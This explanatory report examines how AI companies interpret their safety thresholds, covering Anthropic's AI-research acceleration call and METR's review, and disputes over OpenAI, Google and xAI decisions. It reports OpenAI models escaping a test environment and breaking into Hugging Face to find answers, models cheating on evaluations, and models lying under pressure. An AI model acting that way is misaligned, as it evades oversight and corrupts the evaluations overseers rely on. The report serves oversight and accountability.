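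Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time "without clear justification". They argue that outsiders can't easily tell a legitimate change from a weakening unless the company lists its changes and gives reasons, but they don't conclude that the companies acted in bad faith. They also found that companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" even for decisions as important as a pause, and often leave unclear who has the final say. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers that nobody has yet identified, and for loss of control the companies mostly described research plans rather than protections.

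Besides being old, the scores are limited because the researchers checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. Other readers might also score the same sentence differently. The researchers warn that documents may not reflect practice, too. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI became stricter by introducing new monitoring, while its framework stayed the same.

### Rivals in the rules

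Several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and Stelling and colleagues warn that this could weaken standards collectively. Consistent with this concern, four leading developers gave their rivals' behaviour a larger role in their own rules within about six months. Anthropic broadened its competitor clause in October 2024, Google made its commitments depend on other companies in February 2025, Meta introduced its "uniquely enable" test at around the same time, and OpenAI added its competitor clause in April. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI justified the changes on the grounds that one company can achieve little alone, rather than with evidence that models were less dangerous than they had thought. This pattern across companies is better evidence for the influence of competition than the count of weaker and stricter changes at any one company.

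The four cases are not independent, however, because the companies borrow from one another's frameworks. OpenAI acknowledges in its 2025 framework that its Capability and Safeguards Reports parallel Anthropic's and that Meta's framework influenced its criteria. One company's escape clause can make another's look normal, even if the second company is under no more pressure than before. Imitation can also spread strict rules, as it did with the reports.

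## Did Anthropic call its AI research threshold too late?

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Five days earlier, METR had concluded that the models Anthropic had in July might already have crossed that threshold. METR's staff had seen much of the company's private data, which makes this the best-documented case in which a company and an outsider judged the same models.

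Anthropic intends the threshold as a warning of a feedback loop. If AI models do most of the work of building better models, each generation could take less time to build than the last. People might then have too little time to test a model, or make sure they can control it, before it has helped build the next one. Automated research in fields such as biology could also be dangerous. Anthropic treats AI research as an early proxy for those fields because it understands AI research best.

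### The entry-level researcher

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) contained two thresholds for AI research. A model reached the lower one if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". It reached the higher one by causing two years' worth of progress in one year. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024, so two years of progress in one meant roughly 1,000-fold growth (35 × 35 = 1,225).

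A model that reached the lower threshold needed ASL-3 security and a written argument that Anthropic had reduced the risk from misaligned aims to an acceptable level. A model that reached the higher threshold needed security that could stop theft by hostile states.

In the system cards for the Claude Opus 4 series, Anthropic repeatedly ruled out that the models had reached the lower threshold. But by Opus 4.5, the model scored so near the maximum on all of the company's AI research tests that a better model could hardly score higher. Anthropic also asked the staff who used the model most how much more productive it made them. The median answer was twice as productive, and the mean was more than three times as productive.

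The researcher Hjalmar Wijk, whose comments appear in *wunan's shortform*, suspected that staff were overestimating the effect. He had good reason to doubt their estimates. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish their tasks when they could use AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Even so, Wijk thought the system card contained very little evidence against an imminent, dramatic acceleration of AI research.

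### Sixteen answers

When Anthropic assessed Opus 4.6 in February 2026, most of its autonomy tests were saturated, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold, and in its February risk report it concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

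In May, METR assessed that conclusion in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* and found several problems with the survey. One was that the lowest answer anyone could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Even if all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic would have reported a unanimous "no".

Five employees initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them by direct message and concluded that they had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. Four of them then agreed that the chance was below 50%. The fifth never answered directly, and Anthropic counted this as a "no".

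METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, although it saw only summaries of the conversations. But Anthropic followed up only with people who gave worrying answers, so the follow-up could only make the result more reassuring. If the question was confusing enough that five people misread it in one direction, some of the other eleven may have misread it in the other. The wording could also have influenced the answers. Anthropic told staff at the start that the survey would help it rule the threshold in or out, and it labelled the key table as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

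METR also thought Anthropic had asked too narrow a question, because AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating any researcher's job. For example, models could do all the programming, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people only chose the direction.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the risk report. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had run its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating an important field of research. Anthropic was therefore right about the model. But it made the decision in February, before those months of public use, and the same survey could easily have given the same answer for a more dangerous model.

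Here Anthropic was lenient in its standard of proof, and commercial pressure does not explain this well. Opus 4.6 already had ASL-3 safeguards, and Anthropic had already written a report on the model's capacity for sabotage, which METR reviewed in March, so declaring that Opus 4.6 had reached the lower threshold would have placed few new burdens on the company. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic expected a "no" and designed a survey that made one likely. It then accepted METR's criticism of the missing answer, and METR expected the company to correct the public report.

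### Two years of progress in one

In February 2026, the month it released Opus 4.6, Anthropic dropped the entry-level researcher threshold from its policy. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the test became whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year", an idea kept from Anthropic's higher threshold. This made the rule more lenient, since a model could do everything an entry-level researcher does without doubling the pace of progress. Anthropic also had a legitimate reason to change the test, because some of its own employees had apparently misunderstood the old one.

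The new wording was ambiguous too. Anthropic explained in April that readers could have taken it to mean either that AI abilities improve twice as fast or that researchers get twice as much done. These are very different amounts of acceleration, and Cotra (2026) estimates the difference in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and took no part in METR's assessment of Anthropic.

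A model's abilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on the quality of the training methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, only better methods can account for the extra progress, so methods have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra puts the figure at about two to three times. Researchers also need computing power to try out their ideas. In a simple model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and only labour increases,

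speed of improvement in methods = √(researchers' productivity)

To improve methods two to three times as fast, researchers therefore have to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra suggests that by now they may need to be about ten times as productive, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Doubling their productivity would improve methods only about 1.4 times as fast.

If the threshold had referred to researchers' productivity, Anthropic might have crossed it long before November. Staff had already reported that their productivity doubled with Opus 4.5. In a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced two months after Opus 4.6, they reported a fourfold increase. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticised Anthropic for leaving out basic details, such as what the question was and how long people had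 spent on it. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa instead based an estimate on Anthropic's announcement that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, AI had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagreed.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) settled on the pace of AI progress, which is the harder standard to reach. Anthropic said this didn't significantly change the substance of the policy, which is plausible because the old higher threshold also concerned progress in AI rather than the productivity of the people working on it. The clarification suited Anthropic, but it was also the more natural reading of the rule.

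By July, under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the definition was more detailed. A company can reach the threshold with a single model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It can also reach it if progress doubles, so that a single year brings what would take two years at the baseline pace. Several conditions apply to a doubling:

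- Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it has observed without such help.
- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the increase, rather than more staff or computing power.
- If the trend continues, it must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.
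- Anthropic must "observe or expect" the doubling, so it can declare the threshold met before the faster progress shows up in finished models.

The new baseline can make the threshold harder to reach. Suppose a measure of AI ability rose by an average of 10 points a year between 2018 and 2024, but by 15 points a year during its fastest sustained period without AI's help. Doubling the average would take 20 points a year, while doubling the fastest pace would take 30. The word "expect" can make the threshold easier to reach, because Anthropic doesn't have to wait until progress reaches 30 points a year.

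### "Less than a factor of 2"

Estimates of Anthropic's pace of progress were already close to the threshold in April. *Over eight months of progress in two* discusses the figures in the Mythos Preview system card, where Anthropic reported that its pace had risen to either 1.86 or 4.28 times the earlier rate, depending on where it placed the bend in the trend line.

In August, Anthropic published a risk report covering its models up to 15 July. The company wrote that its leading indicators, which it uses to detect changes early, pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the initial speed-up in 2025, but believed AI had become a key reason the faster progress continued.

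METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic sounded less certain. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

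Anthropic's public statement was literally true, because 1.97 is below 2. But the difference is 1.5%, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research that precisely. Readers of the public report would have concluded that the company was below the threshold, when the private report showed that it might be above it. Anthropic had a reason to keep its internal data secret, but it could have told the public that it was unsure without revealing any.

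In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but considered it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". These judgments are compatible, because an early-warning threshold should be crossed while the danger is still low. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR added that most of the relevant researchers, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the July models had not crossed the threshold.

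### How fast was Anthropic moving?

METR published a broader study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

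The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures:

| Calculation | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate from the index | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
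| Range under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Estimate using models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not choices such as which models to include or what to assume about the difficulty of the tests. Brinsa notes that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure it got when it included all developers. The index may have understated the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models to such tests less than its rivals do.

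The estimate also depends on which models an observer can see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that public models alone could suggest a single jump when Mythos arrived and no other change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models make a lasting acceleration look more likely. Mowshowitz also traces how Anthropic's published estimates of the speed-up changed during the autumn, from 1.5 times or more in the system card for Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 times in the card for a Haiku model.

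METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. If the pace was 1.9 times the old one, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). This may be enough for Anthropic's threshold, which requires only that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

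Cotra concluded from METR's study that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her reading is reasonable, but METR got its figure of two by comparing the past year with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress Anthropic made without significant help from AI. If Anthropic was unusually slow in the earlier period, as METR thought possible, it could have doubled that pace without doubling its fastest one.

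The staff's impressions can't settle the matter either. In informal polls in October, they said the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. Cotra found it striking that this was close to the tenfold increase her calculation requires. But METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and programmers in its 2025 trial had been wrong even about whether AI made them faster.

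METR based its judgment on more than these figures, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR wrote that much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

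### From "may imminently meet" to met

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it had to describe the risks of its business in a prospectus. Zinner compared three versions of the relevant paragraph. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

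On 10 November, Anthropic announced in the next version that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models. It also removed a sentence saying that none of its current models exceeded the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

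The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, seems to contradict this. Anthropic wrote there that it did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". But the system card was about one finished model, while the prospectus was about the company's expected progress. Suppose a gain of 20 points a year would count as a doubling. Anthropic's models have gained 18 points over the past year, and the company forecasts a gain of 23 over the next. No existing model shows a doubling, but Anthropic expects one, so it has met the threshold. Mythos 5.2 also didn't seem close to replacing all the company's researchers and engineers, which is how a single model could meet the threshold by itself.

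The two statements are therefore consistent, but outsiders can't check the more important one. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. The material it had redacted from METR's study also included forecasts for future models.

### How late was the call?

If the July models had crossed the threshold, Anthropic declared the crossing almost four months late. That is a long time for a company whose progress may have doubled, but it is doubtful that they had crossed it. Most of the relevant researchers at METR, the independent assessor with the best information, leaned towards "no". Judged by an outsider's reading, Anthropic was probably not being lenient when it decided not to declare in August.

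Anthropic said publicly that the acceleration was less than twofold after writing privately that it might be more. In both its February and August reports, it overstated how conclusive its evidence was, and both errors favoured the company. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, especially since the same company wrote both reports, but an honest writer's errors should sometimes go against the company's interests.

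The August decision is harder to defend because the word "expect" in Anthropic's policy already allowed it to declare the threshold met on the basis of a forecast. Its best estimate was just below two, and it believed that AI was helping to sustain the faster pace. Unless it thought progress would soon level off, it would have been natural to forecast two or more. Perhaps its forecasts changed between August and November, or it began to give them more weight. The policy doesn't specify how far ahead the company should look or how confident it must be, so it permitted either decision in August.

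Part of the delay came from the evidence. Rising test scores reflect research that has already been done, and it takes several models to distinguish a lasting trend from a single jump. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common threshold based on the observed rate of progress, partly because outsiders struggle to verify the companies' own thresholds. This would make the decision easier to check, but would also make it depend on evidence that arrives late. A threshold based on forecasts can give an earlier warning, but outsiders have to trust the company's forecasts.

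The vagueness of the threshold explains more of the dispute than the late evidence or leniency. METR spent eleven weeks at the company and still considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace unsurprising, so no measurement could have shown the day Anthropic passed twice the old pace. But vagueness doesn't explain why Anthropic kept deciding, despite the doubt, that it hadn't yet met the threshold. It could have treated the threshold as met because it couldn't rule that out, as it did when it first applied ASL-3.

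By November, a declaration also had lighter consequences for Anthropic. Under version 2.2, two years of progress in one would have required the company either to achieve security against hostile states, which it says it can't do alone, or to pause. Under version 3.4, its main commitments are to record and monitor critical development work, study stronger security and test its models' alignment more systematically, none of which requires it to stop. The prospectus also gave it a reason to declare, since a company that hides an important risk from investors can face lawsuits. The timing fits the prediction that companies declare more readily when the consequences are lighter. But this is a single case, and Anthropic's progress was also accelerating, which would have brought the declaration closer under either rule.

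## Which other threshold calls have been disputed?

METR had access to private data when it questioned Anthropic's conclusions, but most people who dispute an AI company's classifications have only the published frameworks and system cards. The Midas Project, for which Gallagher wrote, publicizes many of these disputes through Watchtower, its online record of changes to safety policies and apparent violations of them. Gallagher sorts the cases by whether the company evaded its rules, ignored them or changed them. The group campaigns for outside oversight of AI companies, so its charges need checking against what the companies published.

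### OpenAI and GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires safeguards against misalignment before its staff make large-scale use of a model with High ability in cybersecurity. High ability in biology or AI self-improvement doesn't trigger this requirement. A model that is good at hacking might escape the software that confines it or disable the systems that monitor it.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), it was also the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. In one, it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI couldn't prove that the model was over the High threshold but couldn't rule it out. The company added protections against misuse and,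 as Fortune (2026) reported, initially held back access that would let customers automate the model at scale.

The protections against misalignment were weaker. OpenAI's monitoring system reviewed what the model did when the company's own staff used it, but only afterwards. OpenAI acknowledged that such monitoring couldn't prevent harm well enough to satisfy a Safeguards Report on internal use.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of leaving out safeguards that its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex, and argued that the company might therefore have broken California's law on safety frameworks, which took effect in January. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out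 a long series of actions without human direction. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in indirect tests, and internal experts agreed that the model lacked it. The California Attorney General's office would not say whether it was investigating.

OpenAI's reading has some basis in the text. One column of the framework's table describes each risk, and the next lists the safeguards. In the risk column, OpenAI wrote that a model able to get around its controls could be dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. But it put no such condition in the safeguards column, and two other passages favour the critics:

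- The framework has a separate entry for long-range autonomy, under which a model with this ability and a High rating in any field would need a misalignment report. If the cybersecurity requirement also depended on long-range autonomy, it would add little to that entry.
- OpenAI lists a lack of autonomous ability among the arguments it can make in a report on misalignment safeguards. This suggests that it should have made the argument in such a report, with evidence, rather than used it to show that the safeguards weren't required.

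OpenAI also treated two similar doubts in opposite ways. It assumed the model had High cyber ability because it couldn't rule that out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it had no robust test for it. The evidence in the system card was mixed. OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the simulated attacks, and US government testers watched the model make progress on difficult problems over tens of hours. But the security company Irregular found that the model couldn't solve any of the challenges in a test of multi-stage attacks.

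The critics' reading of the framework is better. OpenAI rated the model strictly but was lenient in deciding which safeguards that rating required. It probably didn't plan this. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, pointed out that the law allows a company to change its framework as needed. OpenAI could have added the missing condition before the release and avoided most of the dispute, so it's more likely that nobody compared the text with the company's plans in time.

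### OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face

Under OpenAI's framework, a model counts as Critical in cybersecurity if it can either exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems or carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

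In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. The models had broken out of a closed test environment and used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, and the other was a more capable unreleased model.

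In *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has …* (Nolan, 2026), several experts argued that the models had probably reached Critical. Johnston thought this was the plain reading of the rule. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, asked whether OpenAI disputed this and whether it would have Critical safeguards before it continued. OpenAI didn't answer these questions, but said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

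The case for Critical was plausible but unproven. The first route is hard to establish because the models broke into one company, which isn't "many" critical systems, and Johnston himself noted that the flaws may not have been severe enough. His example of a severe flaw was one that would give an attacker deep control over a computer's operating system. The second route fits better, because nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, let alone how to do it. Whether they qualified depends on how new their methods were and how well defended the target was.

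OpenAI could have done what it did in February and treated the models as over the threshold because it couldn't rule this out. A precautionary High rating had let it keep selling GPT-5.3-Codex, but a precautionary Critical rating would have required it to halt development. Its silence in July is what one would expect if that requirement affected its decision, but a company in the first week of an investigation might have said just as little for honest reasons. In August, OpenAI described its evidence that Astra might be Critical as separate from the incident, so Astra's later rating doesn't show how the company should have classified the models that attacked Hugging Face.

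The attack also revived the February dispute. The models reportedly worked on their own for days, and Johnston argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy. If so, they needed misalignment safeguards even under OpenAI's narrower reading. The models escaped, so OpenAI either had no such safeguards or had ones that failed. In August, the company began the stricter monitoring described earlier.

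### Google and Gemini 3 Deep Think

Google's dispute was about whether an updated product needed new tests. According to Gallagher, the company had committed to re-evaluating a model after an update with "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026, it updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 reasons for longer. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro.

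The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. The Midas Project inferred that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along, and that the public had used an unannounced model for seven days.

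The inference is reasonable, but the high score doesn't prove it. The same model can also score higher when it reasons for longer, and the comparison with ordinary Gemini 3 Pro doesn't separate this effect from any improvement in the model itself. The earlier version of Deep Think would have been a fairer comparison.

Google's first answer fails even if it was accurate, because the commitment Gallagher quotes depends on how much performance has improved, and a score can rise from 31% to 85% without a new underlying model. The purpose of a new evaluation is to find out whether abilities related to biological weapons or hacking have also improved, since a puzzle test provides little evidence about them. Google's second answer may mean that it ran the tests it had committed to. If so, its fault was mainly that it did not disclose enough for outsiders to check the results it relied on.

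Google had been late with its documents before. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first model card about three weeks later. It said that the release was experimental and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. But the public could already use the experimental version and was exposed to any risks it posed.

### xAI and the 50% limit

In August 2025, xAI (2025) made a dishonesty rate "of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK" a condition for releasing its models. MASK is a set of 1,000 questions that test whether a model will lie under pressure. For example, a tester might tell a model to promote a product and then ask about a fault in it. In a separate conversation, the tester finds out what the model believes about the fault. If the model has a consistent belief and contradicts it under pressure, it counts as lying. A model with no consistent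 belief counts as not lying, so a model with a dishonesty rate of 49% may have answered honestly less than 51% of the time.

Within about a week, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. In the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the company acknowledged that this rate was higher than Grok 4's but didn't mention the limit. It thought the cause might partly be its safety training, which had taught the model to answer anything that wasn't clearly criminal. xAI saw no serious concern, since the model was meant for programming and few people were likely to use it as a general assistant. It also considered the overall risk low because the model's dangerous abilities were weaker than Grok 4's.

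The Midas Project called this ignoring the rule, and xAI's documents support the charge. The August framework contains no exception for programming models, and xAI wrote on the same model card that it ran Grok 4's tests on Grok Code Fast 1 because customers could use the model for general conversation. The closest thing to an exception is a passage that allows the benefits of a certain type of release to outweigh a bad result on one benchmark, but xAI didn't invoke it. The passage gives the example of a release to trusted parties, while xAI offered Grok Code Fast 1 to business customers and through other companies.

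Gallagher argues that loss of control is, if anything, a greater concern for a model that acts on its own than for one that only talks. Grok Code Fast 1 can edit files and run programs. But MASK measures lying in conversation, which may be a poor predictor of whether a programming model would sabotage its user's work. xAI could reasonably have concluded that it had chosen the wrong test. In that case, it should have changed the rule and explained why, rather than release a model that broke it.

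The next models came close to the limit or may have exceeded it. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) presents the option to skip reasoning as an advantage for users who need quick answers. Microsoft's AI model catalogue entry, *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, gives a dishonesty rate of 47% with reasoning and 63% without it. If the second figure is right, xAI exceeded its limit again, this time with a general-purpose model, so the excuse about programming didn't apply.

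| Model | Dishonesty rate on MASK |
|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 (August 2025) | 71.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast (September 2025), with reasoning | 47%, according to Microsoft |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 63%, according to Microsoft |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking (November 2025) | 49% |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 (April 2026), single-agent mode | 27%, on a modified test |

Gallagher describes the figure for Grok 4.1 Thinking as an "honesty rate" of 49%. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) shows that it is the dishonesty rate, so the model met the condition by one percentage point. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is

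√(0.49 × 0.51 / 1,000) ≈ 1.6 percentage points

A model that lied exactly half the time could therefore easily have scored 49%. The result complies with the rule, but the company would have needed a lower score to be confident that the true rate was below 50%.

xAI had a second numerical limit, which has attracted less attention. Its models were to answer fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biology and chemistry. On Grok 4.1, the filter that screens such questions missed 3% of those about biology, but 20% when the tester added text designed to trick it. The model itself might still have refused some of the questions that got through. The framework doesn't specify whether the limit applies to users who try to get around the filter, and those are the users most likely to be dangerous.

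xAI (2025) kept both limits in its December framework. Grok 4.20 then did much better on MASK, at 27%, although xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes the test as a "modified version". The card lists 43% for Grok 4, the same figure as before the modification, so the comparison may mix two versions of the test. xAI gave no result for the model's multi-agent mode, in which several copies work together, because the test interfered with the copies' instructions. It released that mode anyway.

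In June 2026, xAI (2026) removed both numbers and the mention of MASK from its framework. The company still runs the test and, according to its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), corrected that model's MASK result five days after first publishing it. Under the old framework, outsiders could have compared the corrected figure with a limit, but now they have to rely on xAI's judgment that the risk is acceptable.

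### What the two sides disagree about

The critics in these disputes mostly disagreed with the companies about scope, such as whether a limit covered programming models or whether an updated mode needed new tests. None of them said that a company had misreported a score. For GPT-5.3-Codex, they agreed with OpenAI that the model should count as High and disputed only which safeguards this required. Counting High ratings would therefore treat the case as a strict decision and leave out the leniency about safeguards.

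This pattern exists partly because outsiders can see little beyond the published documents. A company that tested its models badly would probably attract fewer complaints than one that published an embarrassing result, as xAI did. The dispute over Anthropic's AI research threshold was about the evidence partly because METR had seen so much of it.

The disputes are also a selected sample. Suppose companies make 100 classifications and get ten wrong, five too strict and five too lenient. A watchdog that looks for broken promises would report up to five lenient errors and none of the strict ones, even though the companies had no bias. These cases show that companies sometimes read their own rules leniently, but can't show how often they do so.

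The number of disputes since 2025 also doesn't show that companies are becoming more lenient. More companies now have frameworks to violate, and California's law has given critics a new reason to look for violations. A complete list of each company's decisions, including undisputed ones, would make a trend easier to detect.

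## Do companies test hard enough to find what their models can do?

A score in a system card measures how well a model did under particular conditions, such as how many attempts it had and which tools it could use. If those conditions bring out only part of what the model can do, the score will be too low, and a company that reports it honestly could still classify a dangerous model as safe.

Careless testing usually makes a model look less capable than it is. A model can fail a task it is able to do because a tool breaks, time runs out or it refuses to answer, and accidental success on difficult tasks is rare. The main exception is cheating, which has become common enough to distort some results.

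### Ten attempts instead of one

Suppose a company gives a model 100 hacking tasks and will classify it as dangerous if it solves at least half. On every task, the model has a 15% chance of succeeding at each attempt. With one attempt per task, it solves about 15 tasks and is far below the cut-off. If it gets ten attempts and needs only one success, its chance of solving a task is

1 − (1 − 0.15)¹⁰ ≈ 80%

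The same model now solves about 80 tasks, well over the cut-off. Five attempts would be enough to cross it, since the model's chance of solving a task is 48% with four attempts and 56% with five.

The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the attacker. Someone breaking into a computer system can let the model try ten times and will know when an attempt works. A beginner growing a virus may need weeks to discover that an attempt has failed, and may not know which of the model's instructions was wrong. Allowing ten attempts could therefore be realistic in a hacking test but too generous in a biology test.

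Extra attempts also help less if the model's failures are consistent. If it always solves the same 15 tasks and never solves the other 85, it scores 15% however often it tries. Real models fail consistently on some tasks and inconsistently on others. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would mainly have helped with the mixed third. The average score alone doesn't show how much a model would gain from trying again.

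### Tools, time and refusals

METR's main measure of AI ability is the time horizon. A model with a time horizon of two hours is predicted to succeed half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. Before the main test, METR tries the model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold and fix trivial causes of failure. It then makes six attempts at each task, about 1,000 runs in all, and checks whether the model was allowed to produce enough text to finish. Without that check, METR couldn't distinguish a model that reached its text limit from one that was unable to do the task.

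These choices can matter more than the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report AI abilities, cites 2024 work by METR on tasks that models do with some independence. On some of these tasks, better elicitation changed the results much more than a newer version of the model did. A company that tests a new model with last year's tools could therefore underestimate its abilities by most of its improvement over the previous version, or by even more than the full improvement.

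Refusals also lower scores. If a model knows the answers to 90% of the questions in a weapons test but refuses to answer 40% of them, it scores 54%. Someone with a jailbreak would get correct answers to the full 90%. In June 2026, OpenAI therefore gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual refusals, along with access to the model's unedited reasoning (METR, 2026).

### Which people, and which cut-off?

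Many tests compare models with people, so the result depends on which people the testers choose. METR hires skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average, but they start each task with little background. Someone who did the same work every day would probably be faster. Because METR measures a task's length by how long its hires take, its figures probably make models look somewhat more capable than those faster times would.

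METR also averages the times of only the people who finished a task, which has the opposite effect. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking the failures into account raises models' time horizons by 28% to 47%. If a company's cut-off were 12 hours, a model that scored 10 hours under METR's method would fall below it, but with the failures included the same model would score between 12.8 and 14.7 hours and exceed it. The estimated doubling time of models' horizons changed by less than 10% in every variation. The human comparison therefore matters much more for deciding whether a model has crossed a cut-off than for estimating how fast models are improving.

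The company must also decide in advance what score would indicate danger. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) criticised Anthropic's February report on Claude Opus 4.6 partly for not doing so. METR found "very limited evidence" of an upper limit on how much the model could do by itself, and few falsifiable predictions about long tasks. If Anthropic had said beforehand that a safe model should fail a particular three-day project, a success would have forced the company to reconsider. Without such a prediction, it could reconcile almost any score with its conclusion.

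METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's own misaligned actions was very low, but said the company had not properly tested some of the claims behind this conclusion. It recommended replacing the survey of 16 employees with more rigorous ways of ruling out dangerous capabilities, and thought it was still feasible to design tests that set an upper limit on what the model could do.

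### Experiments with hidden abilities

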